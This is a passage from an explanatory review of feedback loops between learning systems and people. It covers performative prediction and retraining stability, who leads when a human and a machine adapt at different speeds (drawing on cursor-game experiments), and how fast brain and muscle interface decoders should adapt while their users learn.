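Their example shows why. Each round, the new data equal 1 plus ε times the old data plus ε times the model. At ε = 0.6, raising the model by one unit raises the data by 0.6 in the first round, which looks safe. But if the model then stays fixed, the data keep rising, to 0.96 above the old level, then 1.18, and eventually 1.5. The loop gain is therefore 1.5, and each retraining moves the model 1.2 times as far as the one before. An operator who estimated k from users' first reactions would conclude that the loop was stable. At ε = 0.5, Brown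 and colleagues' limit, the full response is exactly 1.

They also studied a population in which some groups respond to the current model and others to older ones. Retraining still converges under the original condition. With pushback, staggered responses can even improve stability, because the groups' reactions partly cancel. If three equal groups each respond to a different one of the last three models, the linear example stays stable down to a loop gain of −3, compared with −1 when everyone responds to the latest model. The limit for reinforcement remains 1.

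The groups fare unequally while this goes on. In Brown and colleagues' simulation with three groups and ε at 25, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds of ordinary retraining. The difference disappeared as the model settled.

### Retraining on the whole past

When people's influence is too strong for these theorems to apply, a single stable model may not exist. Even if one does, finding it can be computationally intractable, according to a recent result that Farina and Perdomo cite. They therefore use a weaker definition, under which a series of deployed models is stable if no single fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average error on the data that arrived. Farina and Perdomo prove that many standard learning algorithms achieve this, without assuming anything about how people respond.

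On the congested road, ordinary retraining made the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. If the operator instead forecasts the average of all past outcomes, and the first outcome is 1, the forecasts run 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching one half. Each new outcome counts for less than the one before, so the machine adapts more and more slowly, as with the shrinking steps in Borkar's theorem.

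Even after the forecast settles, the road alternates indefinitely between full one day and empty the next, because a forecast of exactly one half brings everyone out and a forecast slightly above it keeps everyone at home. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee covers only the model's errors, so it can hold even while drivers get stuck in traffic every second day.

The guarantee also covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, as when a listener's taste reflects years of playlists. Because such data may never settle, the definition refers to a sequence of models. Farina and Perdomo argue that the result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. That seems too strong for loops that involve taste. Their theorem assumes bounded errors, and its applications to specific algorithms assume a bounded range of models. If a feed drifts until it shows only cooking,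 and its viewer now wants only cooking, it counts as stable because changing it would not suit the viewer better.

### Strong feedback and a stable signal

It is tempting to conclude that strong feedback must destabilise retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that it need not. One of his examples is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Part of the watch time reflects the video's quality, which the model does not affect. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. The rest comes from the prediction itself, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. On average,

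watch time = stable signal + k × prediction

Hardt adds a penalty, δ, on large predictions. Engineers commonly use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty weakens the loop. Each retraining gives

new prediction = (stable signal + k × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

Unless it starts at the stable point, this converges exactly when the size of k is below 1 + δ. The penalty δ reduces the loop gain from k to k/(1 + δ). Slowing the machine cannot do this. A loop with k = 1.2 diverges at every speed, but a penalty of 0.5 lowers the gain to 0.8, so the loop converges. With k = 3 and a penalty of 6, each round leaves only 43% of the previous error. Strong feedback therefore destabilises retraining only if the model passes on too much of it, and the operator can control how much by setting the penalty.

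This makes the predictions inaccurate. With k = 3 and δ = 6, they settle at a quarter of the stable signal, while actual watch time is 1.75 times the signal. Every prediction is too low by a factor of seven, and further retraining won't correct it. The videos are still in the right order, which is all a ranking needs. Hardt says explicitly that the ranking is preserved but the absolute numbers are not.

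Even the ranking is reliable only if feedback is about equally strong for every video. Hardt also solves the case where feedback strength varies. Suppose one clip has a stable signal of 10 and a feedback strength k of 3, a better clip has a signal of 12 and a k of 1, and the penalty is 3. The predictions settle at 10/(4 − 3) = 10 and 12/(4 − 1) = 4. The worse clip ranks first because its audience follows the ranking more closely.

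An alternative to the penalty is to rescale all the predictions to the same overall size after each retraining. Hardt proves that this recovers the order of the stable signal under positive feedback of any strength, unless the starting point is exactly the reverse of the signal. Convergence slows as feedback grows. If feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, his measure of the remaining misalignment shrinks by at least 10% a round, and if it is a hundred times as strong, by at least 1%. Rescaling fails if pushback outweighs the signal, because a correct ranking then produces data in the reverse order, and the next model ranks the worst items first.

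The argument also applies to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. Here the loop gain is the share of generated text, so it stays below 1 if each round includes some real text. If 90% of each new training set is generated and old data are thrown away, the error shrinks by a tenth per round. If all the old data are kept and each new batch has the same proportions, learning is much slower, and every further tenfold cut in the error multiplies the number of rounds needed by about ten billion.

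All of this assumes that the signal is stable. Hardt's basic setup assumes that people respond fully to the current model and carry nothing over from earlier ones, so the AI is the slow side. He does allow the signal and the feedback to change over time. In that case, if the feedback stays weak enough relative to the penalty, the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining, but there may be no fixed point to settle on. If years of recommendations have changed what viewers regard as quality, the signal is partly a result of the model's past influence.

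### Many cautious predictors can add up to chaos

A predictor that is stable alone can be part of an unstable group. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several predictors of the same outcome, motivated by hedge funds that move the prices they forecast. In this setup, each forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, and the pushes add up. After each round, every predictor adjusts its model by a step whose size depends on a learning rate.

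Piliouras and Yu proved that the predictors converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough relative to their combined influence. They also proved that, in models with two features, the system becomes chaotic at any fixed learning rate once the combined influence is large enough. Formally, this means that the system has cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points, any two of which lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again.

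In their simulation, a combined influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05 produced chaos. Near the stable point, each update covers about 21% of the way to the new optimum and k is −14, so the retraining formula gives a multiplier of 1 − 0.21 × 15, or −2.15, and the error changes sign and more than doubles with each update. The models' weights must stay between 0 and 1, so the error cannot grow forever and instead fluctuates irregularly.

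Suppose that this influence comes from fourteen firms with an influence of 1 each. One firm alone would have a multiplier of 0.58 and settle quickly. Eight together would still settle, with a multiplier of −0.89, but a ninth would take it to −1.1 and they would no longer settle. No firm would have changed its learning rate, and testing any one firm's model in isolation would have revealed no problem.

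The theorem proves that chaotic paths exist but doesn't show that most starting points lead to one. However, the simulated path was irregular for all 100 rounds, and it stayed irregular when the predictors had to estimate their errors from samples.

### Drivers and the recommended road

Route guidance is the standard example of pushback. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that sends a departing concert crowd down a small country road, which jams. If the system then sends everyone back to the main road, the loop has begun to oscillate.

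Losing the gap can cause oscillation in models of traffic. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, modelled drivers who choose routes from an app in real time, and found solutions in which the drivers keep switching between highways to save time. They illustrated this with simulations using highway sensor data, but the oscillation is a result of the model. As a remedy, they propose regulating how fast travellers react to congestion.

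*Obscuring digital route-choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* attributes the swings to out-of-date information. In its two-road model and in simulations of a larger network, traffic is stable when the delay is short, but past a critical delay the flows oscillate with growing amplitude and cause congestion. Averaging the information over a long enough period or having fewer drivers follow the recommendations can prevent this. Both remedies fit the linear examples above, because averaging adds one very slow lag and fewer followers mean weaker pushback.

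Experimenters have observed oscillation directly, but in laboratories and without an app. *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023) reports on 17 groups of people who chose repeatedly between two or three routes that became slower as more of them used them. The participants could not talk to one another, and each experiment lasted 75 to 110 rounds. The number of people on each route kept oscillating and never settled. People who learn from their own travel times can evidently keep traffic oscillating without guidance, so oscillation on a road where drivers use an app would not by itself show that the app caused it.

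Experiments that did give people information or advice do not show that doing so causes swings. *Volatile Decision Dynamics* had groups of nine choose repeatedly between two options and measured how often they switched. In one of the five treatments, each player received an individual recommendation, and this advice worked as a remedy for swings. A loop-gain explanation is plausible, since individual advice can split drivers between roads instead of sending them all down the same one. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* describes an earlier experiment with a toll road and a free road, in which informing every traveller brought no significant benefit to any of them. This is evidence that information can be useless when everyone has it, which is a different problem from oscillation.

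Laboratory roads are also much simpler than real ones. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) notes that the experiments it reviews calculate travel times from fixed formulas, one road at a time, and leave out interactions between individual vehicles and correlations between roads. A real jam takes time to build and clear, which adds another lag to the loop. The experiments therefore show that people's own choices can keep oscillating, but the claim that navigation apps make real traffic oscillate still rests on models and simulations.

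## Does the faster or the slower side get the better outcome?

Neither speed is better in every game. If the faster side finishes adapting between the slower side's moves, the slower side in effect chooses first and can learn which choice draws the most useful response. But it becomes the leader only if it judges each choice by the results after the faster side has responded, and some games favor the follower.

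When the follower has exactly one best response to every action, the leader, which is the slower side, cannot do worse than at a Nash equilibrium. It can choose its own Nash action, and the follower's best response is then the other half of that equilibrium. In the invented game between a viewer and a feed, leading raises the viewer's payoff from 2 to 3. But in matching pennies, whoever shows a coin second can win every time, so both players want to be the faster side.

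### How update frequency decides who leads

Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time, rather than assuming that people respond fully to each model, and they let the operator choose how often it updates. They call an operator proactive if it updates more slowly than people adapt (r above 1) and reactive if it updates faster (r below 1). They divide time into epochs, in each of which the slower side updates once and then the faster side updates a fixed number of times.

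The running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it. If the company instead retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the filter they studied is replaced almost at once, and the clicks they get that week depend on the filter that their own emails produced. A spammer who understands this will choose emails based on the filter those emails will produce, which makes the spammer the leader.

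A proactive operator cannot calculate how people will respond, so it must experiment. In the algorithm that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, the operator shifts the model slightly in a random direction, waits while people adapt, and measures its error. It then moves the model in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to the error. Over many epochs, these steps on average move the model in a direction that reduces the error. If the operator's error after people respond is convex, and so has a single valley, the average error approaches its level at the Stackelberg equilibrium with the operator as leader.

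The guaranteed bound on the average excess error shrinks slowly, with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving it takes 16 times as many epochs. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The epochs need not be very long if people follow the slope of a well-behaved loss, because they start each epoch where they finished the last. For example, if the loss is ten times as curved in its most curved direction as in its least curved, and each update removes 5% of people's remaining avoidable loss, about 45 updates per epoch are enough.

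A reactive operator has an easier job, because it only has to refit its model to the current data. If it nearly finishes refitting between people's moves, people's average result approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which they lead. This theorem assumes that people are no-regret learners, meaning that in the long run they do as well on average as the best single choice would have done, counting the model's reaction to that choice. It shows what result slow people get against a fast model if they learn from the consequences of their choices, but not that they will learn this way.

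### When both sides prefer that people lead

Zrnic and colleagues found two common learning problems, one of them linear regression, in which an operator does at least as well by following as by leading. Suppose a company predicts an outcome from a single feature whose true weight is 1, and people who want high predictions can raise their feature by up to 3.

If the company leads, the model is already fixed when people respond, so everyone shifts by the full 3. The company anticipates this and cuts the weight to 0.1, which leaves each person with a gain of 0.3. If people lead, they have to account for the refit, in which a shift of s reduces the weight to 1/(1 + s²). Their gain is therefore s/(1 + s²), which is highest at s = 1, where the weight is 0.5 and each person gains 0.5. The company also benefits, because its loss from manipulation falls from 0.45 to 0.25.

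The order of play matters in this example only because the model is simplified to leave out a constant term. If it had one, the company could subtract a shift that everybody makes.

The other problem is logistic regression, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes. Only people in the negative class, such as spammers, can alter their features, and only up to a limit. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when these people lead than when the company leads. The people's best response to any model is also the one that most harms its performance. If the company leads, it therefore faces the worst case for whatever model it deploys, but if it follows, it can fit its model to what people have already done. People do no worse by leading because they can make the same change they would have made as followers, and the company's best response is then the same model it would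 have deployed as leader.

In simulations with 50,000 epochs of 200 fast updates each, both sides did clearly better with people leading when people could move their feature by 2 and the positive class made up 10% or 50% of the data. When it made up 90%, or when people could move by only 1, the two equilibria coincided, so having people lead was no worse for either side but also no better. Zrnic and colleagues studied which side each party prefers to lead only in linear and logistic regression, with simple goals for the people. They point out that people may be able to choose their own speed. If both sides want to lead, each has a reason to wait for the other, and they may end up not interacting.

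Uber drivers have tried to lead a fast pricing algorithm by logging off together. Surge pricing raises fares when few drivers are available, so drivers in an area log off, wait for the surge and log back in. Warwick Business School's *Uber drivers found to be fighting back against their algorithmic management* describes research based on interviews in New York and London and 1,012 posts from a drivers' website. There, the researchers found drivers organising a mass log-off. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one wrote. PBS reproduces the exchange, in which another driver warns that Uber will find out and the first replies that the company already knows because it happens every week. The University of Warwick notes that drivers get a larger share of the higher fares.

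In this case, the drivers create a shortage to raise the price instead of responding to the current price. Interviews and posts can show that drivers organised log-offs, but not how much the log-offs raised fares.

### People against a machine with seven speeds

The theorem about reactive operators assumes that slow people learn to exploit a fast machine's response. Chasnov and colleagues tested this assumption in 2020 in three experiments with 20 people each. They described the experiments in a 2023 preprint and published the work in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. The figures below come from the preprint or are calculated from its formulas.

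Each person moved a cursor between the left edge of a window (−1) and the right edge (1), which set the human action, h. A program chose its own action, m. The two sides had these costs, which are neither aligned nor opposed:

human's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

People saw only a bar to keep short, whose height was the square root of their own current cost.

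In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, which for this cost means moving a fixed fraction of the way from m to h at every step. The fraction was 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. At 60 steps a second, 0.003 gives a response time of about 5.5 seconds, 0.01 gives 1.7 seconds and 0.1 gives 0.16 seconds. At 1, the machine copies the cursor. At 0, it doesn't adapt, and the experimenters fixed it at −0.2, its Nash action. Everyone played two 40-second trials at each setting, one of them with left and right swapped, in random order.

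When the machine is fixed at −0.2, a person's cost is lowest at h = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. When the machine copies the cursor, m equals h and the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader.

People's actions moved from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine got faster. With the fixed machine, their average action differed significantly from the Stackelberg value but not from the Nash value (P = 0.20). With the copying machine, it differed significantly from the Nash value but not from the Stackelberg value (P = 0.49). The person's cost is 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium and 44% lower, at 0.080, at the Stackelberg equilibrium. The machine's cost is 0.020 at both, so in theory the person gains without making the machine worse off. Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with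 non-quadratic costs and saw the same shift.

### Why this rules out plain gradient descent by the humans

If each side had moved in whatever direction lowered its own cost, treating the other's action as fixed, the two could have settled only where no such direction remained, which in this game is the Nash equilibrium. Their speeds would have changed the path they took but not where they settled. Since people ended up elsewhere when the machine was fast, Chasnov and colleagues infer that people were not doing plain gradient descent.

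A person who moves from −0.2 to −0.1 raises their cost from 0.144 to 0.149 if the machine stays put, but lowers it to 0.116 if the machine copies the move. Plain gradient descent treats the machine as fixed and so stays at −0.2, whereas people evidently responded to something closer to the 0.116.

The participants needn't have reasoned about the machine to do this. They couldn't see its action, but when it was fast, the bar they watched already reflected its response. Chasnov and colleagues simulated a person who tries two nearby positions, lets the machine take many steps at each, and moves towards the one with the smaller bar. This was enough to reproduce the shift from Nash to Stackelberg. Leading a fast machine may therefore take only trial and error, provided that the machine responds before the person judges the result.

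### Why a slow machine does not lead automatically

Zrnic and colleagues prove that a slow operator can reach the equilibrium in which it leads. The cursor game result seems to conflict with this, because the slowest machine got only its Nash outcome.

The difference depends on how the slower side chooses its action. The fixed machine never searched for a better one. A machine that moved very slowly towards the cursor would also end up at −0.2, because it would keep adjusting to where people were instead of accounting for how they would respond. To lead, it would have to try several actions, wait for people to settle after each, and compare its own costs. It would then settle on −0.08, to which a person's best response is −0.16. The machine's cost would fall from 0.020 to 0.016, and the person's from 0.144 to 0.108.

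In ordinary retraining, an operator refits a model to the latest data. Even if the operator does this very slowly, the stable point it reaches is a Nash equilibrium, because the model and people's behaviour are best responses to each other. The proactive operator described by Zrnic and colleagues gets a better outcome because it experiments.

In Fiez and Ratliff's result, the slow player becomes the leader just by following the slope of its own score. This works because their games are zero-sum. When the fast player is at its best response, a small change in its action has almost no effect on its own score, and so almost none on the slow player's. To a first approximation, the slow player therefore has nothing to gain from anticipating the fast player's response. In the cursor game, the slow player can gain from anticipating it.

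### A machine that tunes its rule

In their third experiment, Chasnov and colleagues gave the machine a way to lead. It followed a rule, m = Lh, so its action responded to the cursor instantly, but it updated L only after each pair of 20-second trials. The two trials used slightly different values of L, and the machine compared its median cost in each and adjusted L in the direction that lowered it. It made ten of these adjustments. The machine therefore acted very fast but changed its rule slowly, which gave people time to settle on a best response to each rule.

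The machine moved L from 1, the copying rule, towards 5/11. People were still minimising their own cost, but at exactly 5/11 their best cursor position is 0, which puts the machine at 0 too, and the machine's cost is lowest at (0, 0). This change lowers the machine's cost but raises the person's, from 0.080 under the copying rule to 0.096 at the machine's optimum.

By the end, the machine's cost did not differ significantly from its optimum (P = 0.07), although the rule itself still did (P = 0.01). The preprint reports 20 participants, but its test statistics for this experiment match a sample of ten, so the test could easily have missed a modest shortfall. The result is more convincing because the outcome also moved to the machine's optimum in two variations, one in which the machine started with a rule that ignored the cursor and one in which the experimenters placed that optimum at nine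 different points.

Modelling the human is not always enough to gain from leading. In the second experiment, the machine added a constant to its action in every other trial, estimated from the result how people's actions responded to its own, and chose the best rule against that estimate. But people's responses changed whenever the rule did. Repeating the process ten times moved play towards a point that is better for the human and worse for the machine than the one where it began. The two cost formulas give these values for the predicted outcomes:

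| Outcome | Human action | Machine action | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads by choosing an action (not tested) | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Human leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine models the human's response | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine tunes its rule by its own cost | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

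The Nash equilibrium is the worst of the five outcomes for the human. Even a machine that had tuned its rule entirely for its own benefit left people better off than one that did nothing. This result comes from these particular formulas, so it is weak evidence about manipulative machines in general.

A machine can also use its position to benefit the human. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum in a Repeated Human-Machine Interaction Game* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes a machine that observes only the actions and has no information about the human's cost function. In the simplest version, each round has two trials. In one, the machine holds its action fixed and records where the person settles. In the other, its action follows the cursor, so the person can pull it towards the position they prefer. In theory, the person pulls it half the remaining distance and the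 machine starts the next round from there, so its error halves each round. Among 80 people in this version and 60 in versions with more dimensions, the machine's estimate consistently converged to the human's optimum. The experimenters prescribed the human's cost function in every case, which they describe as a key limitation.

### Showing people more of their costs

People in the cursor game could see only their current cost. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing more would change the outcome. The machine again used gradient descent, with rates of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Each person played four 25-second trials at each rate, and the experimenters recorded the median actions over the last five seconds.

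One display showed the current cost as the radius of a circle. Three groups of 30 people used it in games where each side controlled one or two numbers. In the version with two numbers each, the human's Nash action was −0.25 on both axes and the Stackelberg action was 0.25. People ended near the Nash action when the machine's rate was 0.001, near 0 when it was 0.01, and near the Stackelberg action when it was 0.1. Their costs fell as the machine got faster. The machine's cost was lowest at the middle rate, but only because the experimenters' formulas put its optimum halfway between the two equilibria.

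Another 30 people played the same version of the game with the other display, a heat map. It surrounded the cursor with a grid of 49 dots, with lighter dots marking positions of lower cost. Outcomes still moved from Nash towards Stackelberg as the machine sped up, but they were generally closer to Nash than with the circle. At the middle rate, the human's cost went up.

The extra information could mislead people because each dot showed the cost of a position if the machine's action stayed the same. The map therefore showed the slope that plain gradient descent follows, which leads to the Nash equilibrium. Moving to a lighter dot has the expected effect when the machine is slow, but a fast machine reacts and the colours change. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the map when they could not anticipate the machine, and on the colour at the cursor when the map kept proving wrong.

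However, the display may not explain the whole shift, because the circle version recorded 60 samples a second and the heat-map version 24. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, its response time at a rate of 0.01 was about 1.7 seconds with the circle and 4.1 seconds with the map. A slower machine would move outcomes towards Nash even without a change of display.

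### From one cursor to millions of users

These results probably apply best to machines that adapt to one person at a time, such as the muscle interfaces the same research group has studied. Platforms differ from these machines in ways that affect who leads.

The most important caveat is that one user barely affects a model that learns from everyone. Zrnic and colleagues leave this out by treating the whole population as a single player. In the regression example, people who lead shift their feature by 1 and gain 0.5 each. But a single person among a million could shift by 3 and gain 1.5, because the weight would stay at almost 0.5. If everyone does this, the weight falls to 0.1 and each person gains 0.3, the same outcome as when the company leads, even though the company is the fast side. Users of a shared model therefore need to coordinate to benefit from being slow.

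The Uber drivers had a forum for this, and surge prices depend on the supply in one area, so a fairly small group could raise them. But each driver is tempted to log back in as soon as fares start to rise. The personalised part of a feed is closer to the cursor game, because it responds to one viewer's clicks. Experiments on users who act to shape their feeds test more directly whether viewers exploit this.

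Users also have to connect what they did with what the machine did next. In the cursor game, the cost was always visible and the task had one or two dimensions. Isa and colleagues acknowledge that real action spaces may be larger and real costs unobservable. They also simulated a game in which the human controlled 64 numbers and the machine 128, and the outcome again moved from Nash to Stackelberg as the machine got faster. But the simulated human was programmed to test positions and wait for the response, so although the simulation shows that the mathematics works in a larger game, it doesn't show that people can do the same.

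Delay may be an even bigger obstacle than size. With the circle display, people got only about halfway to the Stackelberg action when the machine took 1.7 seconds to respond. A feed may adapt faster than its viewer's tastes change, which in theory lets the viewer lead it. But the viewer may not notice this, because they would have to link today's clips to yesterday's clicks when many other things also affect what the feed shows.

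Companies have fewer of these problems. They routinely test two versions of a ranking rule on separate groups of users and keep the one that gets better results, which is close to what the machine did when it tuned L. The recommendations may adapt to a viewer within a day while the rule behind them changes over months, so the company can lead even though its feed is fast. How far it leads depends on how long the tests run. A one-week test measures how people's clicks respond, but it ends before most of the change in their tastes.

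## How fast should a control interface adapt while its user is still learning?

An interface should probably adapt within a minute or two at first, then slow down or stop once its user can steer. Early on, an algorithm can fix a badly fitting interface sooner than a person can learn to work around it. Later improvement comes mostly from practice over several days, and practice helps only if the interface responds in much the same way each day.

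Brain and muscle interfaces record electrical signals from neurons or muscles, and an algorithm called the decoder turns them into commands, such as the velocity of a cursor. Engineers call the user's half of the loop the encoder, meaning the signals the user produces for each intended movement. The two-learners problem is that the decoder has to fit the user's signals while the user is learning which signals move the cursor, so each is adjusting to something the other keeps changing.

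### One round of updates on each side

Suppose a user wants a cursor to move at a speed of 1. The user's signal has strength e and the decoder multiplies it by d, so the cursor moves at a speed of de. At the start, e is 0.5 and d is 1, so the cursor moves at half the intended speed. In each round, the decoder's best response is 1/e and the user's is 1/d, where e and d are the values from the previous round.

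If only the decoder updates, d becomes 2 and the cursor moves at the right speed. If both sides make the full correction, d becomes 2 and e becomes 1, so the cursor moves twice as fast as intended. Both sides then correct for that, and the cursor returns to half speed.

| Share of the correction made each round | Cursor speed after one, two and three rounds | User's final signal |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder 100%, user 100% | 2, 0.5, 2 | never settles |
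| Decoder 50%, user 50% | 1.13, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Decoder 100%, user 10% | 1.10, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Decoder 10%, user 100% | 1.10, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.92 |

The last two rows have identical cursor speeds, but the user's signal has barely changed in one and has nearly doubled in the other. Any pair of values with de = 1 is a solution, and the side that adapts more slowly ends up closer to where it started. A test of cursor control would therefore not detect a large difference in how much the two users had learned.

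With real signals, fitting a decoder also requires some idea of what the user intended. Engineers usually show a target on the screen during training and assume the user is trying to reach it.

### Rates that are too slow or too fast

*A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2017) models a human and a machine as two linear learners that share one loss function, so both try to reduce the same error. In simulations, the pair easily stalled or got out of step at some settings, but they converged quickly when the machine's learning rate was within a broad middle range. This range depended little on the human's settings.

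They then had people control a cursor under distortion while the machine also adapted. Intermediate rates of machine adaptation again gave the best performance and the best behavioural ratings. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, describes the task as one-dimensional tracking with a mouse.

That makes the result more relevant to the first minutes with an interface than to long-term skill. The participants could already use a mouse, so they only had to adjust to the distortion, whereas someone with a new brain implant has to learn which patterns of neural activity move the cursor. A "middling" learning rate also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of seconds, because it doesn't specify how often updates happen.

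### Updates every 90 seconds and every 5 milliseconds

SmoothBatch, a method that Orsborn and colleagues introduced in 2012, updates a brain decoder about every 90 seconds. It fits a new decoder to the latest batch of data and deploys a weighted average of the new and old decoders. The averaging limits how much the cursor's behaviour can change in one update. The method reaches a good decoder even when the initial one is arbitrary.

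Shanechi, Orsborn and Carmena (2016), in *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling*, tested much more frequent updates in a rhesus monkey over 89 days. They divided the recording into 5-millisecond intervals, each short enough to contain at most one spike (the electrical pulse of a neuron), and updated the decoder after every interval, or 18,000 times in the time SmoothBatch takes to update once. Performance converged faster and more consistently than with batch updates, whatever the decoder's initial parameters.

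The advantage may be that the monkey didn't have to wait for the decoder to update. A batch method leaves the user with the initial decoder until the first batch is complete, and if that decoder is bad, the user has a frustrating minute and a half.

Shanechi and colleagues also stopped adapting the decoder once performance had converged. The monkey then used the fixed decoder, including for tasks that were not used to train it. The experiment therefore supports fast adaptation at the start, in one animal, but provides no evidence for continuing to adapt afterwards.

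### Skills that take days

Users also learn at more than one speed. In *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023) review experiments in which researchers altered a decoder that the subject could already control. When the change rotated the cursor's movements, subjects compensated within tens to hundreds of trials, mostly by aiming elsewhere. Learning a new decoder with a population of neurons took several days, as did adapting to changes that required neurons to fire together in new combinations.

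The slower kind of learning is more durable. Subjects can recall a mapping they have learned, and it resists interference from other tasks. Part of this learning seems to be credit assignment, which here means discovering which neurons affect the cursor. This can take days and may depend on sleep.

According to Dadarlat and colleagues, fully retraining the decoder every day disrupts learning, especially when the set of recorded neurons also changes, but occasional adaptation does not. In experiments including one from 2014 by Orsborn and colleagues, occasional adaptation produced signs of skill similar to those seen with a fixed decoder, even though the recorded signals drifted. The neurons' relationship to movement also became stable, but it changed less than with a fixed decoder. The two-number example behaves the same way, because the more of the correction the decoder makes, the less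 the user has to change.

An update every 90 seconds can be harmless even though a daily update is disruptive, mostly because of the size of the change. SmoothBatch keeps part of the old decoder at each update and can stop after one session, so the user returns the next day to a familiar mapping. Full daily retraining discards the mapping, so if a skill takes five days to form, the user has to start over each day before learning it.

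Fast adaptation can produce better early performance and still be a poor long-term policy. In the first ten minutes, the cursor mainly needs to go roughly where the user wants, and a decoder can achieve that by fitting whatever signals the user produces, however clumsy. Over a month, performance depends more on how precise and repeatable those signals have become, and only the user can improve them.

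### A muscle interface at two speeds

Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues compared how a fast decoder and a slower one affected both performance and the user (*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Fourteen people each wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and used their muscle activity to make a cursor follow a target that moved unpredictably in two dimensions. Each person did 16 five-minute trials, and the decoder started each trial with random settings.

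The decoder was a grid of numbers, D, that converted 64 muscle signals into a horizontal and a vertical velocity. The program took the last 20 seconds of data and calculated the best-fitting decoder, D*, by minimising

velocity error + λ × (size of D)²

The velocity error was the gap between the cursor's velocity and the velocity that would have taken it to the target. The penalty λ kept the decoder from amplifying the signals too much. The program then deployed

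new D = α × old D + (1 − α) × D*

Each update replaced 75% of the old decoder in the fast condition (α = 0.25) and 25% in the slow condition (α = 0.75). Updates were meant to come every 20 seconds but came about every 18. The fast decoder moved most of the way to a new settled state in one update, or about 18 seconds, and the slow decoder did so in four, or about 72 seconds.

People tracked the target better with the slow decoder throughout the trial. Their error also fell by a larger percentage between the first and last 30 seconds (P = 0.0001). Neither the choice of random starting point nor the penalty significantly affected this improvement.

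To measure the users' learning, Madduri and colleagues estimated each person's encoder from each 20-second stretch of data, using linear regression to predict the muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors. The encoders changed less over a trial when the decoder was fast (P < 0.001). The combination of encoder and decoder also moved away from the theoretical values for perfect tracking with the fast decoder, but towards them with the slow one.

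The two-number example explains only part of this. It predicts that users change less when the decoder adapts quickly, because the decoder has already removed the error. But it also predicts that performance should be just as good, and performance was worse.

Noise may explain the rest. Madduri suggests that a slow decoder is less affected by random fluctuations in muscle activity and effort. If the random errors in D* are independent from batch to batch, the update formula implies that the fast decoder has about twice the random error of the slow one, and that its random jumps between updates are about 3.5 times as large. A fast decoder could then perform worse even if the user learned nothing. The experiment can't separate this effect from a real mismatch between two learners.

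The evidence on users' learning is also weaker than the evidence on performance. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, points out that the estimated encoder depends on the situations the user meets, which change with the decoder. The paper's proof constructs a user who keeps changing while the estimate stays the same, so a smaller change in the estimate does not prove that the user learned less. Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder to help separate the user's response from the effects of the changing situation.

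"Slow" is also relative here. In pilot experiments, a middle setting (α = 0.5) did not differ significantly from the slow one, and nobody tested a rate slow enough to stall adaptation. With α at 0.99, about 85% of the random starting decoder would have remained after five minutes, and people would probably have struggled to steer at all. The results therefore fit those of Müller and colleagues, who found that a broad range of rates worked well and that rates above or below it caused problems.

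The experiment provides little evidence about lasting skill, because the decoder restarted from random settings every five minutes. But people made smaller errors in the second block of eight trials than in the first, so some of what they learned carried over from one decoder to the next.

The decoder's penalty setting also affected people's behaviour. A higher penalty made the decoder amplify signals less, and on average users produced stronger muscle signals to keep the cursor's speed up, though some accepted a slower cursor. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, Gillam (2026) quotes Burden, one of the study's senior authors, on a possible use in rehabilitation, where an interface could elicit muscle activity that is hard to request by instruction. A decoder that quickly accommodates whatever the patient already does would defeat that purpose.

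### Is intermittent control chaotic?

Muscle-controlled prostheses that work well sometimes stop working well for no obvious reason. In *Myoelectric Co-Adaptation*, a University of New Brunswick thesis, Al-Tahir (2021) attributes this to chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until long-range prediction is impossible.

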